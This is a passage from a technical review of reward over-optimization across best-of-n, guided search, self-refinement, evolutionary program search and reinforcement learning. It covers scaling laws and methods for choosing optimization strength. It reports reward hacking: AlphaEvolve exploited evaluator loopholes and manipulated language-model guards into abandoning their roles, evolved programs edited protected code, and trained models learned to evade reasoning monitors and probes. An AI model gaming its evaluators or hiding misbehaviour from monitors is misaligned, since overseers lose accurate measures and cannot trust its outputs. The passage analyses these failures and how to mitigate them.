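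To find the cause, they examined failed searches that used the value model, with $b = 8$ and $K = 64$. They counted a partial solution as valid if at least one of 16 completions on MATH, or one of 4 on GSM8K, reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of failures, depending on the model and benchmark, the search had generated valid partial solutions at some step and discarded all of them. In the rest, it had failed to generate any.

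This way of counting probably attributes too many failures to the scorer. Suppose all 64 candidates are equally poor, each leading to the right answer 1% of the time. With 16 completions per candidate, each has a 15% chance of being counted as valid. About ten of the 64 will then be counted as valid, and however the eight survivors are chosen, they will include none of those ten 28% of the time. Over several steps, the analysis would usually record a selection failure that no scorer could have prevented.

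A test of random selection gives stronger evidence against the value model. Yu and colleagues drew the surviving candidates at random, with probabilities given by a softmax of their scores. The scores estimate a probability, so they lie roughly between 0 and 1. At a temperature of 10, a candidate scored 1 gets only about a tenth more weight than one scored 0. This nearly random selection kept at least one valid partial solution more often than taking the scorer's top eight did, by 6.1% on MATH and 11.2% on both unfamiliar sets. The test covered single rounds of selection, so it doesn't show that a complete search would solve more problems this way. The study also used only 7-billion-parameter models, and larger scorers with more training data might make fewer of these errors.

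### Why pruning keeps the scorer's mistakes

Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, explain such failures with the statistics of extreme values. They call a partial answer viable if it can still lead to the right answer. Taken literally, this covers every unfinished answer, because a model can always notice its mistake and start again, so the argument makes more sense if "non-viable" means that the model rarely recovers from that partial answer.

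They assume that each score is the partial answer's true value plus a limited bias and some random noise. The noise follows a normal distribution and is independent from one candidate to the next. Suppose the search keeps only the top candidate, and the pool contains $N^*$ viable candidates and $N^-$ dead ends. For any number $a$, the chance of keeping a dead end is at least

$$\Phi(a)^{N^*}\left[1 - \Phi(a + \gamma)^{N^-}\right]$$

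Here $\Phi(a)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $a$, and $\gamma$ is the largest noise-free advantage of any viable candidate over any dead end, measured in standard deviations of the noise. The first factor is the chance that the noise on every viable candidate stays below $a$. The second is the chance that at least one dead end gets enough positive noise to overcome the full advantage. A dead end that wins because of noise is another case of the winner's curse, here among unfinished answers.

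The bound can be well below the actual risk. This table gives exact figures for the case where one viable candidate is truly better than every dead end by two standard deviations of the noise.

| Candidates | 2 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of keeping a dead end | 8% | 18% | 41% | 62% |

But a larger pool usually contains more viable candidates. If one candidate in 16 is viable, a pool of 64 has four viable candidates, and the chance of keeping a dead end is 20%, half the chance with a pool of 16. Joo and Klabjan acknowledge that the effect of a larger pool depends on this balance. In the example, as with best-of-n, independent normal noise alone can't make extra candidates harmful. The drop in coverage that Yu and colleagues saw with larger pools therefore points to systematic errors, such as a scorer that overrates a particular kind of wrong step.

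Small risks add up over a long answer. A search with a 2% chance of choosing a dead end at each step fails on about 45% of thirty-step problems. The paper's abstract states that dead ends become more likely to get spuriously high scores as reasoning gets deeper, but its model assumes that the noise never grows with depth, so the accumulated risk is enough to make longer searches fail more often. Keeping more partial answers reduces the risk at each step, because the search then fails only if dead ends fill the whole beam.

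Joo and Klabjan's remedy, maximin search, is to keep partial answers that score well but differ from one another. At each pruning step, it looks for the set $S$ of $m$ candidates that maximizes

$$\sum_{i \in S} s_i - B\sqrt{\sum_{i,j \in S} k_{ij}}$$

where $s_i$ is a candidate's score and $k_{ij}$ measures how similar two candidates are, from 0 to 1, using the process reward model's hidden states. The second sum includes each candidate paired with itself, for which $k_{ii} = 1$. If the scorer's error varies smoothly, so that similar candidates have similar errors, the penalty is the largest total error the set could have. The search therefore maximizes the set's worst-case value.

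Suppose two nearly identical candidates score 0.90 and 0.88, and a third, quite different one scores 0.80. With $B = 0.3$, the similar pair is worth $1.78 - 0.3\sqrt{4} = 1.18$, while the 0.90 and 0.80 pair is worth $1.70 - 0.3\sqrt{2} = 1.28$. The search keeps the second pair, so a single error is less likely to inflate both scores.

The extreme-value theorem doesn't explain why this penalty works, because the theorem assumes independent noise and the penalty addresses shared errors. If the noise were independent, two similar candidates would protect against it as well as two different ones. In practice, there are also no true scores for calibrating $B$, so the method guesses its size from how much the reward model's scores vary within an answer.

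Joo and Klabjan tested two small models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, with a 1.5-billion-parameter process reward model. These are their accuracies on MATH-500 for one returned answer:

| Model and number of answers | Best-of-n | Guided search | Maximin search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 16 | 75.2% | 72.4% | 76.8% |
| Qwen, 64 | 76.8% | 76.6% | 78.8% |
| Phi, 16 | 63.4% | 63.2% | 63.8% |
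| Phi, 64 | 65.8% | 66.4% | 70.2% |

They report that maximin search improves on ordinary guided search by a relative 17% to 35% on average, but the two small AIME contests inflate these figures. On AIME 2024 with Phi and 16 answers, accuracy doubled from 4.4% to 8.9%, a gain of little more than one problem. Some AIME scores also differ between the paper's text and its results table, and the relative gains in the table average between 3% and 28%. Across the 16 combinations of model, benchmark and budget, the average gain is about 2.1 percentage points over ordinary guided search and 1.4 over best-of-n. They claim the best result for maximin search in 14 of the 16 combinations, but four of those are ties.

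Maximin search adds almost no running time, so even a gain of two points is worth having. Ordinary guided search was slightly worse than best-of-n on average, but its accuracy rose in all eight comparisons when the budget grew from 16 to 64 answers. As in the first experiment by Yu and colleagues, the larger budget kept the same fraction of candidates at each step, so these comparisons didn't test stricter pruning.

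### Revising an answer against a judge

A decoder can also search by revising complete answers. In self-refinement, a model writes an answer, a judge scores it and suggests changes, and the model rewrites it. The judge is often the same model with a different prompt. The model sees the judge's feedback before each rewrite, so the loop optimizes for the judge's score.

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, ran an early test of this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both long since superseded. They started from 23 human-written college application essays. One copy of the model acted as judge, rating each essay from 1 to 10 against a rubric, and another acted as author, revising it five times. Three human annotators rated each version with the same rubric. No annotator saw two versions from the same sequence of revisions.

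With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores and then leveled off, while the human scores fell in the last round. Grammar and punctuation were the only qualities for which both scores kept rising. Human ratings of the essays' depth, detail and style stopped rising after the first revision or later fell. Pan and colleagues call this in-context reward hacking because the scores diverge within a conversation, not through training. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were also too high, but the human scores rose in the later rounds.

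The judge's scores diverged from the human ones when the judge and author saw the same number of earlier rounds, and they diverged more with three rounds than with one. When one saw more rounds than the other, the difference between the judge's scores and the human ones wasn't statistically significant.

Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and judge, as copies of one model, share blind spots, so the essays drift toward text that both overrate. But in their own experiment, a third copy of GPT-3.5, which rated each essay without seeing the conversation, gave scores close to the human ones. If the essays had come to exploit the model's blind spots, this copy should have overrated them too. The conversation itself seems to have inflated the judge's scores, perhaps because it showed the author following the judge's advice. Giving a judge the same essay in every round would show how much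 its scores change without any revision.

This differs from best-of-n with a fixed reward model, where the same text always gets the same score. It also suggests having a fresh copy of the judge score the final version without the history, a safeguard that takes little compute. That removes errors from the conversation, but not those built into the judge model.

### Evolving programs against an evaluator

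Other loops replace the judge with a program. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, keeps a population of programs and asks language models to modify some of the best ones. An evaluator, usually supplied by the user, runs each new program and scores the result, and the high scorers become the starting point for the next round. The whole search happens at inference time, with no training on the target problem (*New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, 2026).

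*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve improved on the best known solution in 23 cases and matched it in 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). The paper also reports a "cheating phenomenon," in which the system exploited loopholes in the evaluator instead of solving the problem.

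In one case, AlphaEvolve had to find graphs with as few triangles as possible for a given density of edges. Plotted against edge density, the minimum triangle density forms a curve, and each graph is a point on or above it. The evaluator joined these points with straight lines and rewarded a small area underneath. But parts of the true curve bulge upward, so a straight line between two points on it can pass below it, through combinations of densities that no graph can achieve. AlphaEvolve placed its points to cut off as much of these bulges as possible and got a score better than the true optimum. The researchers noticed because they already knew the optimum. They replaced the straight lines with a boundary that can never fall below the true curve, and the search then converged on the right answer.

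For other problems, they closed loopholes in advance. One problem was to find how many equal, infinitely long cylinders can all touch one another. Rounding errors could let an invalid arrangement of nearly parallel cylinders pass, so the evaluator accepted only contacts inside a fixed cube.

The evaluator is harder to fix when it contains a language model. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve wrote programs that questioned three guards, some of whom might lie, to find a \$110 prize. Cheap language models played the guards, and the score was the average winnings over 36 arrangements of guards and prizes. AlphaEvolve soon found a logically perfect strategy, but it won only \$83 on average because the guards misunderstood its complicated questions. Clearer wording raised this to \$94. AlphaEvolve then began to manipulate the guards into abandoning their roles, and the average rose to \$96, \$98, \$103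 and finally the full \$110, with a program that no longer solved the puzzle.

A loop that climbs gradually like this can reach exploits that best-of-n would almost never find. Suppose an exploit needs three changes to a program, and the model makes each one in 1% of its attempts. All three appear together once in a million samples, so best-of-1,000 finds the exploit 0.1% of the time. If each change raises the score by itself, a loop that builds on its best program needs about 100 attempts per change, or 300 in total. Best-of-n can move at most roughly $\ln n$ from the reference model, but this limit doesn't apply to a loop, because each round samples from a new prompt that contains the previous winners.

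These exploits are common enough to affect ordinary use. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports on 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. It describes reward hacking as a frequent failure but gives no rate. One program created a new type of list and redefined its length. An AI critic checked each evaluator for known loopholes before the search began and caught many, but new exploits still appeared often. Users typically ran a short trial, inspected the winning programs' output, and restarted with a corrected evaluator.

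Similar failures occurred with OpenEvolve, an open-source system modeled on AlphaEvolve. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) used it to find rules for discarding a language model's stored data about earlier tokens, which saves memory. One evolved program left out the line that cut its list down to the allowed size, so it discarded nothing. The evaluator didn't check the list's length. The researchers added that check, corrected the programs, and reran the tests. In a second case, the search altered code it was supposed to leave alone. OpenEvolve marks such code but doesn't prevent changes to it, and its default prompt doesn't mention the marking.

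An evaluator can also mislead without an obvious bug. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design probes and reports unintentional reward hacking. The evolved probes also improved on the starting design by less on test data than their search scores had suggested. Such a gap doesn't prove that a program exploited the evaluator, because the winner's curse alone could produce it.

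## When pressure at inference exploits a signal as training does

AlphaEvolve's programs exploited their evaluators even though no model's weights changed, and reinforcement learning against a faulty reward leads to much the same failures. Best-of-n usually fails more mildly. Gao and colleagues began this line of comparison in 2022 by applying best-of-n and reinforcement learning to the same reward models.

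### Two optimizers, one set of reward models

Their gold model had 6 billion parameters. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response in each, and the experimenters used 90% of the pairs to train proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized the outputs of a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Most of the reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty.

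With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fit the average gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The starting model scores 0, and each method has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. A larger $\alpha$ makes the gold score rise faster, and a larger $\beta$ makes it start falling sooner. Setting the derivatives to zero gives the peaks.

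| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Value of $d$ at the peak | $\alpha/2\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Gold score at the peak | $\alpha^2/4\beta$ | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Value of $d$ where the gain is gone | 2 times the peak | 2.7 times the peak |

The two methods need very different amounts of computation to reach the last row. Suppose the gold score for best-of-n peaks at 3 nats, or about 54 samples. The gain disappears when $d$ doubles, which takes 12 nats, or about 440,000 samples. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grew in proportion to the steps. By these curves, a run would lose all its gain if it continued for 2.7 times as many steps as it took to reach the peak. Operators could train that far by accident, but few could draw enough samples to overoptimize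 best-of-n to the same point.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to 1,000 samples (about 6 nats), and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000 samples (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning curve is less reliable. Its slope is infinite at the origin, so it can't be right for very small changes.

Larger proxies had smaller $\beta$, so they withstood more optimization. More preference data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, and repeating the data four times didn't improve them. Replacing the 1.2-billion-parameter language model with a 6-billion-parameter one reduced the gain from optimization, since the larger model started from a higher score, but hardly changed the divergence at which the score peaked. A KL penalty in training acted much like stopping earlier. It didn't improve the gold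 score at a given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to damage it, so a KL limit that is safe for one method can't be carried over to the other. The two methods looked much more alike when the gold score was plotted against the proxy score, though reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the scores and reached a higher peak gold score.

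Results on single prompts are erratic in ways that don't show in the averages. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 with a small proxy returned "A sponge," with a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a description of a tornado (−0.34), and best-of-30,000 returned a description of a pothole (0.55). The gold model scored the pothole higher than the right answer, and the experiment treats that score as the true reward.

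### What later experiments changed

The rise and fall also occurs in methods that have no separate reward model, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, on Pythia models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. They allowed each model seven different amounts of divergence and had GPT-4 judge the resulting summaries. Quality rose and then fell as the allowed divergence grew. With the loosest settings, quality often peaked after a quarter of the training data.

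Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve fit these results well, but a quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fit about equally well, so the results don't show that training follows a different formula from best-of-n. The 1-billion-parameter model deteriorated almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no overoptimization. This agrees with the earlier finding that larger proxies are more robust, because in these methods the language model also serves as the reward model.

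Best-of-n can also fail with far fewer than thousands of samples. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an experiment by Dubois and colleagues in which a quarter of the preference labels were wrong, about the rate at which human raters disagree. Drawing more than 16 samples made the results worse. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (2026) extends the finding to models that control robots.

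Gao and colleagues computed the divergence of best-of-n, plotted on the horizontal axis, from the formula that Beirami and colleagues later proved to be only an upper bound. The curves may therefore overstate how far best-of-n moved at large $n$, especially on prompts with short answers. The original study also varied the amount of preference data but did not fit a law to it, which Aouad and colleagues have since tried to do.

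### A limit on how common an exploit can become

Best-of-n can return a response only if the reference model produces it in at least one of $n$ draws. The chance of that is at most $n$ times the chance of producing it in a single draw, so

$$q(y) \le n\,p(y)$$

The same limit applies to any set of responses, such as all those that exploit a particular flaw. If the reference model produces such an exploit once in a trillion responses, best-of-60,000 returns one at most once in about 17 million runs.

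KL divergence imposes no such limit. Suppose a trained model behaves like the reference model except that it returns the one-in-a-trillion exploit 1% of the time. Its divergence from the reference is 0.22 nats, about the same as that of best-of-2, which would return the exploit at most twice in a trillion responses. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) notes that in offline reinforcement learning, where a program learns from fixed data, ratios of this kind control how errors measured on the original data carry over to the optimized policy.

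Some researchers have proposed such a limit as a safeguard in itself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) announced Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction of actions. Sriraman and Block's variant of best-of-n does much the same with responses.

Other methods allow much larger increases, because their limits multiply from one step to the next.

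| Method | Largest possible increase | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | $n$ | 1,000-fold for 1,000 samples |
| Keeping one of $K$ candidates at each of $T$ steps | $K^T$ | 1 billion-fold for 8 candidates and 10 steps |
| Tilted distribution with rewards in a range of width $R$ | $e^{wR}$ | 485 million-fold for $w = 2$ and $R = 10$ |
| Reinforcement learning or gradient steps without a constraint | None | – |

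Even without a limit, training may not find the exploit. Reinforcement learning also learns from samples, so it can't directly reinforce a response it never draws. It reaches rare responses through more common ones. Suppose an exploit combines twelve independent choices, each of which the model makes 10% of the time, so all twelve occur together once in a trillion responses. If each choice raises the score by itself, best-of-1,000 will usually return a response with five or six of them. Training can make each choice more common separately, and once each occurs 90% of the time, 28% of responses contain all twelve. If only the complete set raises the score, neither method is likely to find it.

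### When the model learns to change the signal

Training also spreads an exploit to prompts where nobody applied the signal. A model that learns to add confident filler to one kind of answer may add it to others, whereas best-of-n has to find the filler again for every prompt. But best-of-n can exploit an error in the signal that is specific to one prompt, which training might never learn because the error doesn't generalize.

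A more serious difference is that training can change how the model produces the signal. If training penalizes whatever a monitor flags in a model's written reasoning, the model can learn to keep misbehaving in ways the monitor misses. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) cites work by Baker and colleagues (2025) that documents such evasion.

The same monitor would have a milder effect at inference. Suppose a model takes a shortcut openly in 9% of its answers and silently in 1%. If a decoder redrew every answer whose reasoning mentions a shortcut, silent shortcuts would appear in 1.1% of the final answers. The decoder would miss them, but it would hardly make them more common, because redrawing answers doesn't train the model to hide its shortcuts.

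Probes raise the same concern. When a decoder uses a probe to select answers, the hidden states still come from the model the probe was trained on. Training against the probe can change those hidden states, so that the probe's score improves while the behavior it is meant to detect continues. Wehner and Fritz review mixed evidence. Gupta and Jenner found that models learned to evade simple linear probes during reinforcement learning, but that probes that used attention or responded to the strongest activation resisted this. Cundy and Gleave found that training against a lie detector could produce either honesty or evasion, depending on the setup.

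Wehner and Fritz ran a small test on Gemma-3-1B, with a single random seed. They used a probe to choose the preferred response in each pair, then trained on the pairs with DPO. The share of toxic responses fell from 23% to 14%, and the probe still ranked toxic responses above harmless ones 98% of the time. In a second version, they passed the training gradient directly through the probe. The probe's accuracy then dropped slightly below its level after ordinary fine-tuning, while newly trained probes stayed accurate. The model may have partly evaded the original probe without hiding toxicity from probes in general.

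A decoder that takes gradient steps on hidden states until a probe classifies them as acceptable is more like the second version than like best-of-n. It too can change the hidden states without changing what they were supposed to indicate, but the effect lasts only for that response.

### Self-certainty as a selector and as a reward

Researchers have used self-certainty both to select answers and to train models. In tests by Kang and colleagues, selecting answers by self-certainty raised accuracy on MATH from 49% to 57%, with no sign of a decline up to 64 samples. Intuitor, a reinforcement learning method, uses average self-certainty as its only reward. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes what happens when this training continues.

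They trained three small models on MATH problems, kept the version of each that scored best on a validation set, and averaged its accuracy over 12 mathematics and science benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Trained on self-certainty | Trained on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.7% | 24.9% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0% | 34.5% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2% | 43.5% | 43.8% |

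For both Qwen models, training on self-certainty gave most of the benefit of training on correct answers. But to decide when to stop, the experimenters needed correct answers for the validation set. When they continued training Qwen3-1.7B from step 30 to step 80, its average self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5 while its validation accuracy fell from 73.4% to zero. Llama's accuracy also fell to zero.

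The models became more repetitive as they deteriorated. In one example, a model needed the divisors of 284. It computed 284/2 = 142, then repeatedly listed and checked the divisors, leaving out 142 each time. Its self-certainty was higher than that of the best version of the same model.

By contrast, Kang and colleagues had found that repetitive responses got low scores among ordinary samples. Both findings can hold because self-certainty depends on the model's own predictions. Selection doesn't change those predictions, but training can change them so that repetitive responses score high.

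Lu and colleagues tried to slow the collapse by randomly discarding up to 40% of the responses used for training, but final accuracy still fell to 15% or less. Their own method, SIF, was more stable, with an accuracy of 76.4% at step 40. It ranks each response's tokens by certainty and compares responses at ten points along the ranking, so that a few extremely certain tokens can't determine the result. A response earns a reward only if it beats at least three-quarters of the others at eight or more of the ten points.

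### When selected answers become training data

Inference and training are harder to separate when engineers use selected answers to train the next model. Beirami and colleagues give the example of Llama 2, which its developers fine-tuned on best-of-n outputs, and cite several later methods that train a model to imitate best-of-n directly. The trained model then reproduces the selector's preferences, including its mistakes, in a single draw.

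Repeating the process removes most of the protection that best-of-n provides. If a model learns to imitate best-of-4 perfectly and then becomes the reference model for the next round, two rounds amount to best-of-16, and twenty amount to best-of-$4^{20}$, or about a trillion samples, though each round draws only four responses per prompt. A real model would imitate its training data imperfectly and might never see the rarest exploits, but it could still approach them gradually, as in the example with twelve choices.

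Test-time training updates a model's weights on the very questions it has to answer, without the correct answers. TTRL, one such method, samples several answers to each question and treats the most common one as correct. Lu and colleagues tried test-time training with self-certainty as the reward. Qwen3-1.7B's average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 42.6% to 45.4% partway through, then fell to 42.7% by step 40. Accuracy rose and fell in the same way during Intuitor's ordinary training, though an operator might think of test-time training as inference because it happens on the user's questions. SIF kept most of its gain over the same 40 steps and finished at 47.2%.

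### Why rare, large errors matter

How badly optimization goes wrong also depends on how often the proxy makes very large errors. The proxy score can be written as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ is the error. The error is light-tailed if the chance of exceeding a given size falls at least exponentially fast as that size grows, as it does for a normal distribution. It is heavy-tailed if the chance falls more slowly than any exponential, as in a power law.

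In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that weakening the KL penalty makes the average true reward grow without limit if the true reward and the error are both light-tailed, the error is independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit. This holds even though some of the optimization goes into increasing the error. They also prove that if the error is heavy-tailed, then for any average proxy score, some policies reach it while staying arbitrarily close to the reference model, with no improvement in true reward.

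For example, suppose the chance of a score above $t$ is $1/t^3$, so that one response in a billion scores above 1,000. A policy that returns such responses 0.5% of the time adds at least 5 points to the average score, with a KL divergence of only 0.07 nats. A policy that uses responses scoring above 100,000 can add the same 5 points with a divergence of about 0.001 nats. If the chance of a score above $t$ were $e^{-t}$ instead, either policy would have a divergence of about 5 nats. The theorem proves only that the low-divergence policies exist, and training may not find them. Best-of-n would need at least 5 million samples to reproduce even the first policy, because that policy makes the extreme responses 5 million times more common.

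Heavy-tailed errors can still erase the gains from ordinary selection. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies the effect of keeping only the options with the highest proxy scores. The next table applies its approach to a true reward spread evenly between 0 and 1. The proxy's correlation with the true reward is 0.96 in both columns.

| Responses kept | True reward, exponential error | True reward, power-law error |
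|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top 10% | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Top 1 in 560 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Top 1 in 2,700 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Top 1 in 89,000 | 0.91 | 0.56 |

With exponential errors, stricter selection eventually stops helping but does no harm. With power-law errors, the highest scores come mostly from huge errors, which are about as likely for bad responses as for good ones, so the average quality of the selected responses falls back toward its starting value. The two proxies perform almost identically on the top 10%, so you couldn't tell them apart by testing at that level.

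El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rule of thumb for power-law errors. Under this rule, a proxy with a correlation of 0.99 shouldn't be used to select anything narrower than the top 14%. The rule can be too cautious. In this example, it would stop selection at the top 30%, but the true reward peaks near the top 10%.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores of ordinary text from a language model looked approximately normal. They then used a gradient-based search to find token sequences that the larger model scored highly. The best sequence scored about 2.6 points above the average response, but it was so improbable that returning it 1% of the time would require 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only 0.026. The search didn't cover every possible sequence, so more extreme scores may exist.

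These measurements suggest that heavy tails don't explain the decline that Gao and colleagues saw. Kwa and colleagues attribute it to errors that depend on the true reward, and a variant of one of their examples shows how such errors can cause a decline. Suppose quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scorer is exact except for responses with a quality between −2 and −1, where it adds normal noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The noise is light-tailed, and the scorer is unbiased at every level of quality. But as selection gets stricter, almost all of the highest scores belong to responses with noisy scores, and the average quality of the selected responses approaches −1.

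Gao and colleagues interpret their own curves similarly. They attribute part of the $\alpha$ term to independent noise, which dilutes gains, and most of the $\beta$ term to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, on which its scores become unreliable. Maier and colleagues go further and argue that strong optimization plausibly harms the true goal by default. The evidence supports their concern about dependent errors more than it supports a general expectation of heavy tails.

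### When inference behaves like training

Inference can do as much damage as training when exploits are already common among ordinary samples. In the report's first best-of-n example, padded answers made up 1% of responses, but best-of-100 returned one 63% of the time without any learning. The $n$-fold limit doesn't prevent this, because 100 times 1% is already 100%.

When exploits are rare, a search's chance of finding one depends on whether it can build on its own successes. A loop that revises its best program can assemble an exploit piece by piece, as reinforcement learning does. Within a single conversation, self-refinement can drift toward outputs that a judge overrates. Gradient steps can directly raise the probability of a rare token, and with the right noise and enough time, an idealized version of them has the same output distribution as KL-regularized reinforcement learning. A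 decoder that keeps the best of eight candidates at each step is an intermediate case, because the limit on how far it can shift the output distribution grows with the length of the answer.

Storing the results of inference makes it more like training, even if the weights never change. An evolved program saved to a library, or an answer saved to an agent's memory, can carry an exploit into later tasks.

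For plain best-of-n, an operator can use the $n$-fold limit to bound the risk in advance. Suppose reviewers read 3,000 ordinary responses to typical prompts and find no exploits. The true rate is then below 0.1% with 95% confidence, so best-of-10 would return an exploit less than 1% of the time. For best-of-1,000, the limit rises to 100%, so the review provides no guarantee. The review also doesn't help with a loop or an unconstrained gradient method, whose outputs can be far more extreme than anything the reviewers read. The bound also assumes that the reviewers can recognize an exploit.

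## Setting how hard to optimize

The n-fold limit bounds the damage best-of-n can do, but it doesn't determine how many samples give the best answers. To find that number, an operator has to collect true scores for some responses.

### Measuring the curve

The procedure is much the same for any decoder with a strength setting:

1. Collect prompts like those the decoder will face, and draw many responses to each from the reference model.
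2. Score the responses with the proxy, and score at least a sample of them with a trusted measure, such as human ratings, known answers or a stronger reward model.
3. Plot the average true reward at each strength.
4. Choose the strength with the highest average, and check it on prompts that played no part in the choice.
5. Repeat all this when the prompts, the reference model or the scorer changes.

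Guided decoders, gradient methods and revision loops write text that the reference model might never produce, so the operator has to run them at each strength and score the outputs. Best-of-$n$ is easier because one pool of responses covers every $n$ up to the size of the pool. If the proxy ranks $K$ responses from lowest to highest, the best of $n$ random members has rank $j$ with probability $\binom{j-1}{n-1}/\binom{K}{n}$. In a pool of 32, best-of-4 returns the top response 12.5% of the time and the second 11.3%. Averaging the true rewards, weighted by these probabilities, estimates the value of best-of-4 without sampling more responses.

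Results from a pool don't guarantee how larger $n$ will perform. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) simulated a scorer with mildly heavy-tailed errors. The average true reward was still rising at 512 samples, although they prove that it must eventually fall back to the average of a single draw.

Choosing the setting that scores best on the trusted measure also puts some optimization pressure on that measure. It therefore helps to keep another measure that is never used to select answers or settings. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites a case from Wahi (2026) in which a changed prompt raised a model's score for well-aligned rationales from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model had learned to mimic the expected wording, but its precision at identifying defects, which was measured separately, hadn't improved.

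One curve for all prompts can hide a decline in some of them. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering*, a robot-control model proposed up to 75 actions at a time, and a simulator with deliberate errors scored them. Over all 60 cases, the share of episodes completed safely rose from 43.8% with one candidate to 47.0% with 75. But in one group of human-interaction tasks, with one type of simulator error, the share fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75. The experimenters chose that group because it showed the effect, so it isn't typical.

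Gui and colleagues tested the whole procedure on public data with 32 responses per prompt, covering 13 reward models and five tasks. They split the prompts in two, chose a cap on $n$ with one half, and measured its benefit on the other. They applied a cap only if the top eighth of responses by proxy score had a lower average true reward than the whole pool. Six of the 65 combinations of reward model and task met this condition, all in code generation. For those six, capping $n$ raised accuracy by 9.2 percentage points over best-of-32. Selecting with three of the reward models, including one with 340 billion parameters, made the code worse from the second sample on.

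That trigger would miss many problems. In the earlier example where the 5% of responses that the scorer rates highest are worthless, the top eighth by score has an average true reward of 0.55, against 0.45 overall, so the operator would apply no cap. Best-of-32 would then have an average true reward of 0.18, a decline that the full curve would show.

### Solving for the peak

HedgeTune, the method that Khalaf and colleagues propose, finds the peak with calculus. It first replaces every proxy score with its percentile $u$. If $r(u)$ is the average true reward at percentile $u$, best-of-n has an average true reward of $\int_0^1 r(u)\,n u^{n-1}\,du$. Treating $n$ as a continuous number and setting the derivative to zero gives

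$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1 + n \ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0$$

A program estimates $r(u)$ from the scored sample, searches for the $n$ that solves the equation, and rounds it.

In the same example, the average true reward is $\frac{n}{n+1}(0.95)^{n+1}$, and the condition becomes

$$\frac{1}{n(n+1)} = -\ln 0.95 \approx 0.0513$$

The solution is $n \approx 3.9$, which rounds to 4. The curve is nearly flat there, with values of 0.61, 0.62 and 0.61 for three, four and five samples, so a small error in the estimate does little harm. When several settings perform this similarly, the smallest $n$ uses the least computation and applies the least optimization pressure.

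A solution of the equation can also be a low point or one of several peaks, because the theorem that the curve has a single turning point is false in general. Gui and colleagues prove instead that the curve of true reward against $n$ can't have more turning points than $r(u)$. If $r(u)$ rises and then falls, the operator can safely stop at the first $n$ where another sample doesn't help. Otherwise, computing the whole curve is better, and this takes little work for best-of-n because $n$ is a whole number and the same pool of samples can be used for every $n$.

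The main difficulty is collecting the true scores. Khalaf and colleagues describe this as a one-time calibration, but their experiment with trained reward models covered 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each. That is about ten million gold scores, which was feasible only because another model produced them. Human raters can score far fewer. About half of the responses that best-of-64 returns come from the top 1% of the proxy's ranking, but a random sample of 1,000 responses would give raters only about ten from that group. An operator can do better by ranking all the responses with the proxy, sending raters mostly top-ranked ones, and correcting for the uneven sampling when estimating $r(u)$.

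### Softer selection

Instead of drawing fewer samples, a decoder can choose less strictly among them. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduced a version that draws $n$ responses and returns response $i$ with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(w\,r_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp(w\,r_j)}$$

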